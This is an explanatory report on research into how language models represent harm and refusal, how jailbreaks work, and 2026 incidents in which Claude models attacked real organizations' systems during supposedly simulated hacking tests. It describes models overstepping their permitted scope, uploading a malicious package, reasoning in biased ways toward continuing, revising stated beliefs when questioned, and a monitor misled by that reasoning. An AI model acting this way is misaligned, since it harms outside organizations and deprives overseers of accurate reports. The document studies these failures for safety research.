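Activations at the end of the request seem to reflect whether it is harmful, and those at the end of the prompt what the model is about to do. Subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones at the end of the request gives a *harmfulness direction*. For example, if activations had only two numbers and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones, the direction would be (4, 0). A similar subtraction at the end of the prompt gives a *refusal direction*. In Llama 2, the two directions are nearly perpendicular, with an angle of about 84 degrees between them (a cosine of about 0.1).

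Clusters alone are weak evidence, because harmful and harmless requests may also differ in phrasing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on models' activations to detect harmful prompts. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on prompts from the same collections as the training data, but they caught between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful prompts in an unfamiliar collection. The researchers then made harmful prompts harmless without changing their structure, for instance by replacing a bomb with bread, and the classifiers still labelled most of them harmful. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, accuracy on the harmless versions rose to between 83% and 100%. The classifiers had learned to detect phrasing more than harm, although the activations may also have contained information about harm that the classifiers did not use.

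The second column of the table also has a rival explanation, which *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges. The activations at the end of the prompt might still reflect how harmful the model judges a request to be, and the model might have misjudged the requests it wrongly accepts or refuses.

### Steering the judgement and steering the refusal

Zhao and colleagues tested what the directions do by adding them to a model's activations while it processed a request, a technique called *steering*. Adding either direction made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests. This shows that both directions affect behaviour, but not whether they change the model's judgement or push it towards refusing.

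They separated the two by describing a request to the model and asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. A judgement of harm now calls for a word of agreement. The conference slides by Zhao and colleagues give these answers:

| Request | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
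| Make a weapon | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The same harmfulness direction makes a model refuse a harmless request and answer "Certainly" when asked whether the request is harmful. This is good evidence that the direction changes something like the model's judgement of harm, because a direction that only favoured words of refusal could not also produce the "Certainly".

The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Zhao and colleagues infer from the unchanged "No" for the cake that the model's judgement stayed the same. But adding this direction also turned "Certainly" into "No" for the weapon, so it seems to make "No" more likely whatever the request. If so, the model would answer "No" for the cake even if its judgement had changed. Repeating the test with "No" as the answer for a harmful request would help. In the online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and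 refusal separately*, a reader objected that saying "No" to this question is not a refusal. The respondent accepted that the direction may produce words of refusal without being a decision to decline.

The wide angle between the directions does not by itself show that there are two mechanisms. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports geometrically distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, but steering along them had broadly similar effects and mainly changed how the model worded its refusals. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) also shows that directions at right angles need not be independent under intervention.

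### Harm that registers too late

Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks greatly weaken the refusal signal but leave the harm signal strong. They built a detector from the harm signal and tested it on persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2. The detector classified 75% of them as harmful, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. If the detector rarely raises false alarms, Qwen2 represented most of these prompts as harmful but complied anyway, and it may have missed the harm in the rest. The harm signal also changed little when the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests.

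Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, followed the signals into the model's answer. They tested three kinds of successful jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B and measured both signals near the end of the network:

| Jailbreak | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigns the model a persona | Present | Suppressed | Both strong |
| Rewrites the request | Suppressed | Present | Both strong |
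| Disguises the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both weaker, but above harmless answers |

When a request is rewritten, the model seems to miss the harm at first and then register it while writing the harmful answer. The answer could therefore begin as a capability failure and become something closer to a goal failure. Chua and colleagues say that the signals come too late to redirect the answer. However, they found the harm direction for answers by comparing the activations behind harmful and harmless text, so the signal may partly reflect the subject the model is writing about. The second row also shows that the model can answer despite a refusal signal.

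Their remedy, HARC, is a form of fine-tuning that links the two signals. Let *p*<sub>harm</sub> and *p*<sub>ref</sub> measure how closely the activations point in the two directions, and let *m* be the desired minimum. For a harmful prompt, part of the training penalty is

max(0, *m* − *p*<sub>harm</sub>) + max(0, *m* − *p*<sub>ref</sub>).

Suppose *m* is 0.5 and a request has a harm signal of 0.6 but a refusal signal of 0.1. The penalty is 0 + 0.4, so the training pushes up the refusal signal. A similar penalty applies during the answer. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, next to those of ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, were:

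| Measure | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion succeeds | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Rewriting succeeds | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Disguise as code succeeds | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Refuses harmless prompts in one test | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |

Chua and colleagues say their method was weak against code because it can strengthen an existing harm signal but cannot create one. That fits the idea that disguised requests succeed because the model misses the harm. But ordinary fine-tuning, which does not deliberately link the harm signal to refusal, also worked well against persuasion and rewriting and badly against code. HARC's penalty also strengthens the harm signal itself, so its success does not show that only the link to refusal was missing.

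### The same harm in different languages

A model that refuses in English and complies in another language looks like a clear case of mismatched generalization, and one possible explanation is that it fails to recognize the harm in the other language. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, tested this in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and major Indian languages. In the middle of the network, the harm direction was nearly the same in all six languages they studied, with a cosine of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. The direction was almost at right angles to the change that accompanied a refusal.

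They then took harmful requests in Indian languages that the model had answered and added the harm direction at every step of its reply. The model now refused 65% of them, but only 4% of harmless requests. A large enough disturbance might make a model refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, but a random direction of the same size produced refusals in only about 13% of the harmful cases. Steering along the refusal direction did not work reliably. However, *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al., 2025) reports that refusal directions from one language transfer well to others, so Sarvam-30B may not be typical.

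The gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the harm direction was larger in English, at 37.4, than in the Indian languages, at 22 to 25, so Kompella and Mahajan slightly overstate their case when they conclude that the difference between languages is not a failure to detect harm. If a model refused whenever the strength of the harm signal multiplied by its weight in the decision exceeded 30, then with a weight of 1 it would refuse at a signal of 37 but not at 24. Raising the weaker signal to 31 would fix this, which suggests that the model recognized the harm too faintly. But raising the weight to 1.3 would also fix it, which suggests that the model gave the harm too little weight.

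Both kinds of repair worked to some extent in Sarvam-30B. Halving the output of a late component that opposed refusal, without strengthening the harm signal, made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had answered before. The success of one repair therefore does not show that the description behind the other was wrong.

### Different weights for producing and recognizing harm

If a model used the same machinery to recognize harm and to write harmful answers, one ability could hardly work without the other. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested this by deleting weights. They scored each weight by multiplying its value by the rate at which the model's error on a harmful answer changes with that weight. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a rate of −0.2 scores −0.1, so setting it to zero would raise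 the error by about 0.1. They deleted the weights that contributed most to harmful answers, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

Deleting 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-weight model, greatly reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks. The models could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. In a separate test, deleting the weights for refusal left the ability to write harmful answers largely intact. Producing, refusing, explaining and detecting harmful content depended on mostly different sets of weights.

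These results make it plausible that a model could recognize harm and still produce it, but they do not show that this happened in any particular jailbreak. Orgad and colleagues also stress that the deleted weights are necessary for harmful answers but are only part of the mechanism. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the ability to produce such answers.

When the researchers also prevented a pruned model from refusing, it often replied to harmful requests with incoherent text. The pruned model was harmless because it could not give a useful harmful answer. GPT-3's reply to the shoplifting question was similarly harmless because it did not answer the question.

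### Phone agents that are safe or incapable

An agent that operates a phone can avoid harm only because it is incapable, and this is easy to mistake for good judgement. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 700 moments from real phone use at which the next action could be safe or unsafe. In one, a user wants to download a song, but the screen asks for a paid subscription. Asking the user first is safe, and subscribing without permission is unsafe. An agent that taps an irrelevant part of the screen also spends no money, but it has not shown caution.

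Tang and colleagues counted these three outcomes separately for eight agents, using the 684 cases that they could score automatically. Five of the agents show the range:

| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | No useful action | Safe share of useful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 60.3% |
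| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 20.2% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |

AutoGLM usually did nothing useful, and it chose the safe action less than a third as often as Gemini. Counting only unsafe actions would still rank it second safest of the eight agents, ahead of Gemini. Across the eight, skill at ordinary phone tasks correlated strongly with taking any useful action (0.906) but only weakly with the share of those actions that were safe (0.239).

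In a smaller test, removing the screenshots raised the average rate of useless actions from 35.3% to 77.0% and cut unsafe actions from 13.0% to 4.1%. The agents were therefore safer by the usual measure, even though they could see almost nothing. But the rate of useless actions depends on more than ability, since Gemini's rose from 30.0% to 46.5% when Tang and colleagues changed the instructions about when to ask permission.

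Even without the useless actions, the unsafe ones remain ambiguous. An agent that subscribes without asking may not have noticed the price, or may have noticed it and gone ahead. Tang and colleagues describe unsafe choices as bad judgement, but their test does not check what the agent had noticed. One could ask the agent in a separate run what the button would do and whether the user had agreed to pay. If it answers correctly and still subscribes, it is less likely that it failed to read the screen.

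### A harm signal without belief or concern

Zhao and colleagues call the harm signal a model's belief and measure it by which cluster an activation falls into. A sceptic can object that a smoke detector also has a state that correlates with smoke, and nobody thinks it believes there is a fire. Steering experiments partly answer this objection by showing that the harm signal affects both what the model says about a request and whether it refuses, in ways that suit the question. Guiding different responses appropriately is part of what a belief does, but a few tests fall well short of showing that the signal does everything a belief does.

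The model could learn what people consider harmful just from reading, so none of this shows that it cares about harm. *Harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory study, found that directions from late in a model's initial training could modestly steer the finished chat model, while directions from later stages of training steered it much more effectively. Initial training teaches a model to predict text, so information about harm may be available before anyone trains the model to act on it.

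A harmful answer after a clear harm signal is not necessarily a goal failure. The model may register the harm but lack a working mechanism for turning that signal into a refusal, much as a working smoke detector cannot make sprinklers run if their pipe is blocked. Similarly, an agent may represent a coin without that representation affecting its moves. "Disregard" fits better if the harm signal makes the model less likely to answer but other factors outweigh it.

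An experimenter could test whether a model disregards harm by giving it increasingly harmful requests, all with the same instruction to stay in character. If the model complies with the minor requests but breaks character for the serious ones, harm seems to affect its decision. If it complies with all of them even though its harm signal grows, the signal probably has little influence on its choice. The experimenter would also have to check that the model registered the minor requests as harmful, since it may have complied with them only because it missed the harm.

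## The Claude cybersecurity incidents of 2026

A model that recognizes an attack as harmful may still go ahead if it thinks the target isn't real. In July 2026, Anthropic found that several of its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests it had intended as simulations. On 30 July, Anthropic attributed these failures mainly to a false belief that the systems were part of a simulation. On 9 September, after experimenting on the models, it called their behaviour misaligned.

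The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer network and find a hidden piece of information, the "flag". In its instructions, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they could access the internet. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

### The July verdict and its critics

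Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). It argues that no model pursued a goal of its own. The models did the task they were given, mostly while believing that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Anthropic thought this belief was arguably reasonable, given the instructions. Good exercises also contain realistic details, so a target that looks real may be simulated.

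The July account already included some awkward evidence. Claude Mythos 5 planned to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, because a document in the exercise suggested that its target would install a package with that name. It wrote in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026, which was correct.

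Critics thought Anthropic had been too lenient. They suspected that Claude had adopted whatever belief allowed it to carry on, in which case the belief was part of the misalignment and could not excuse it. They also objected that Anthropic had inferred the models' beliefs from their written reasoning, which can omit or misstate what leads to an action. They wanted researchers to examine the models' activations, and to insert contrary thoughts into the written reasoning to see whether the attack stopped. They pointed out that comparing three models in three different exercises could not show which model was better aligned.

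Other readers accepted that Mythos 5 might care about real harm but be confused about where it was. One of them proposed a server on the public internet that a model would have to query before any attack to find out where it was. The answer would stop a confused model, but a model that did not care about real harm could ignore it.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that had seen similar behaviour from Mythos 5 in its own tests, was more cautious about what the model believed. It said in August that it was not yet sure when the model had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Ciaran Martin, who formerly ran the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gave a diagnosis that did not depend on the model's beliefs. He told Scientific American, for *AI agents went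 rogue again*, that the common failure in the incidents at Anthropic and other companies was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

### The tests on Mythos 5

By September, Anthropic had run several of the experiments the critics wanted. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concedes that the company should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. The new diagnosis is *biased reasoning*, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify one's actions, and *recklessness*, which means persisting with a task even when this could cause harm.

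Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence. It showed separate copies of the model the output of each command from the original run, without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to come from real systems. During the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions, treated it as part of the simulation after 72%, and did not address the question after the rest.

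Mythos 5 could therefore tell real output from simulated output. The comparison is weaker evidence of bias, because the copies had not read the instruction saying there was no internet access. Suppose this instruction justifies odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each clue is four times as likely to appear on the real internet. After one clue, someone who started with even odds should be 80% sure that the internet is real, but someone who had read the instruction should be only about 4% sure. After four independent clues, even the second person should think the internet is probably real, at odds of 256 to 99. The clues in the actual run were not fully independent, since an excellent replica of the internet would produce all of them, but there were far more than four.

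Anthropic also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might peaked at about 88% shortly after the model had committed to uploading the package, when it should have stayed high. It fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, more than a thousand actions later. It rose again to about 40% after the software condensed the model's record of its work for the second time. This suggests that the model's own earlier statements had been influencing it, although the first condensation had no such effect.

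Anthropic then edited the run at chosen points and let the model continue:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Clues that the internet is real, just before the model commits to its plan | Statements that the target may be real rise from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acts outside the exercise about 45% of the time |
| A line stating that the host is on the public internet and is not a replica | The model never uploads the package by its original route, but looks for a simulated way to do so in 22% of reruns |
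| A reminder of which systems are in scope, immediately before the next action | The model stops in 90% of reruns |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | The model stops in 40% of reruns |
| A question about harm, described as a private note that operators will not read | Acknowledgement of possible harm rises from 13% to 27% |

A model that cares about real harm could still produce the first result. The 88% is the share of reruns in which the model said that the target *might* be real, not the probability it gave. Suppose the model assigns a value of 1 to finishing the exercise and −*H* to attacking a real system. It should carry on as long as the probability that the system is real, multiplied by *H*, is less than 1. When Anthropic asked for this probability at one point in the run, the model answered 5%. A model that carries on at 5% must have an *H* below 20, and one that stops when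 it is certain must have an *H* above 1. Any value between 1 and 20 fits both the first and the second row, because the clues might leave the probability below 1/*H* while the explicit statement raises it above 1/*H*.

The second row therefore supports the view that Mythos 5 was confused, since the explicit statement served much the same purpose as the proposed server. A confused model that cared about real harm might also look for a simulated registry, as Mythos 5 did. But a low *H* is itself a fault in the model's goals. If the clues had raised the model's estimate to 50% and it still carried on, *H* would be below 2, meaning that it would treat an attack on an outside company as less than twice as bad as failing an exercise.

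The scope reminder was about permission, so the fading of its effect doesn't depend on what the model believed about the internet. The model may have lost track of the instruction after a few turns, which would be a capability failure, or its drive to continue may have outweighed the instruction. An experimenter could help distinguish these explanations by asking the model, just before it acts, which systems are in scope.

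The change seen with the private note suggests that some of the model's answers were not plain reports of belief, since who will read an answer has no bearing on whether the internet is real. Anthropic says the effect is not large. In a more revealing exchange, a questioner reminded the model that it had given a 5% chance that its target was real and had said it would not attack a real target. Instead of stopping, the model called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%, although it had since learned only that its answers conflicted with its plan. More generally, when the model admitted some possibility of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it switched to claiming certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

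Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. At 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, output from tools that translate activations into words showed signs that the model took it to be real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools can produce false explanations. It also warns that the wording of a question affected the answers. A model restarted halfway through a run may also continue the harmful behaviour already in its record. Other language models graded most of the outputs, so Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates.

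### What the other models seemed to believe and want

Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. When questioned, the model said 89% of the time that this was a real operating company and 75% of the time that the model had authorization. It often supposed that the company had an arrangement with the organizers.

Anthropic tested these two beliefs by changing one factor at a time. In unedited reruns, the model acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed the rate (67%). A notice that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator lowered it to zero. Because the model's decision depended on permission, the best explanation is that its goal was to find the flag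 on systems it was allowed to attack, and it mistook this system for one of them.

That belief was careless, because the model could have worked out that it was false. The model questioned its authorization in only 1.5% of reruns, but when the researchers asked who had granted that authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, it always conceded that it had no permission.

The third model, an internal research model, spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. It later recognized a real company's name and stopped attacking, which Anthropic cited in July as an encouraging sign. When Anthropic later reran the model from that moment for up to ten actions, the model backed off only 5.5% of the time. It never backed off when the company name was fictitious, but always did when Anthropic inserted a sentence into its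 reasoning saying that the situation was real.

If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would need about 120 more actions to reach an even chance of having stopped. If the chances were closely linked, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is the case.

These pairs fit the three models best:

| Model | Belief | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | The company is real and has agreed to take part | Find the flag on systems it may attack |
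| Internal research model | The internet is a replica | Find the flag without attacking real outsiders |
| Mythos 5 | The internet is probably a simulation | Find the flag, with limited weight on harm to real outsiders |

The sentence inserted into the research model's reasoning is a strong intervention because it supplies the conclusion that the model usually failed to reach. The model acted on that conclusion once its reasoning contained it, but this does not explain why the model so rarely reached it on its own.

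### Evidence from outside Anthropic

In UK AISI's separate incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project maintained by a real person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They edited the summary from which the model resumed its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it attacked in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

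This result is harder to explain as mere confusion than Anthropic's is. But the answers and the attacks came from separate continuations, so being asked a question may have prompted the model to think about something it would otherwise have ignored. Among the continuations in which Mythos 5 and the other models attacked, the share containing any explicit reasoning about harm ranged from 11% to 57% across models.

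Järviniemi and colleagues also counted arguments that they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but human programmers who use Claude keep such files too. Every invalid argument they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 made such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of ability is a poor explanation for them. The researchers conclude that the cause was probably *motivated reasoning*, in which the goal of completing a task influences what the model concludes from the evidence.

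There is still no independent account of Anthropic's own incidents. Anthropic agreed to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and UK AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses a different document and is based on that document alone.

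### When the wish to finish shapes the belief

Radical interpretation tries to separate beliefs from goals, which is much harder if one shapes the other. Suppose a restaurant owner who badly needs to open tonight persuades himself that the fish smells fine. He would never serve fish he knew was bad, so his false belief explains why the customers fall ill. But on his day off he would have noticed the bad smell at once, so his wish to open explains the false belief.

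If Mythos 5 was like the restaurant owner, its failure was both a capability failure and a goal failure. It was a capability failure because Mythos 5 misjudged its situation and would probably have abandoned its original plan if it had judged correctly. It was also a goal failure because Mythos 5 misjudged the situation by giving too much weight to finishing the task. Anthropic's two verdicts would then be partly compatible, since the July verdict describes the belief that led to the attack and the September verdict describes what produced that belief. But the suggestion in July that the belief was arguably reasonable would be wrong.

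One-sided errors may not come from motivated reasoning, though. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. A model that had attacked only simulated systems might never have learned to separate "attack simulated targets" from "attack whatever leads to the flag", an ambiguity similar to the one in the CoinRun agent's training. Or the model might have learned the right rule but also learned to strongly expect every target to be simulated.

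An experimenter could distinguish a learned expectation from a motivated belief by keeping the evidence the same and removing the pressure to finish. Anthropic came close to this when it told the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up in every rerun within four turns of losing its original target. From the point where it was considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of reruns. Pressure to finish clearly affected what the model did, but it is still unknown whether it also affected what the model concluded. If a model that was free to quit judged the same evidence to be real, the wish to finish would be the likely cause of the false belief. If it still believed it was in a simulation, the learned expectation would be the better explanation.

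A training experiment gives some support to the motivated explanation. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it more exercises designed to teach appropriate limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning more biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. Learning when to give up seems to have made the model's reasoning about evidence less biased. But the extra exercises may also have taught it to judge situations better, and Anthropic did not identify a single root cause.

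Simulated tests of newer models are also hard to interpret. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they said, correctly, that the environment was fake. A model can reach a true conclusion through motivated reasoning, so researchers have to examine how it got there. Järviniemi and colleagues add that newer Anthropic models more often suspect that their alignment is being tested, which may explain some of their better behaviour.

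Motivated reasoning can also mislead the systems meant to catch it. Anthropic gave the original Mythos 5 run to a monitor, a language model that reviews other models' work for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.
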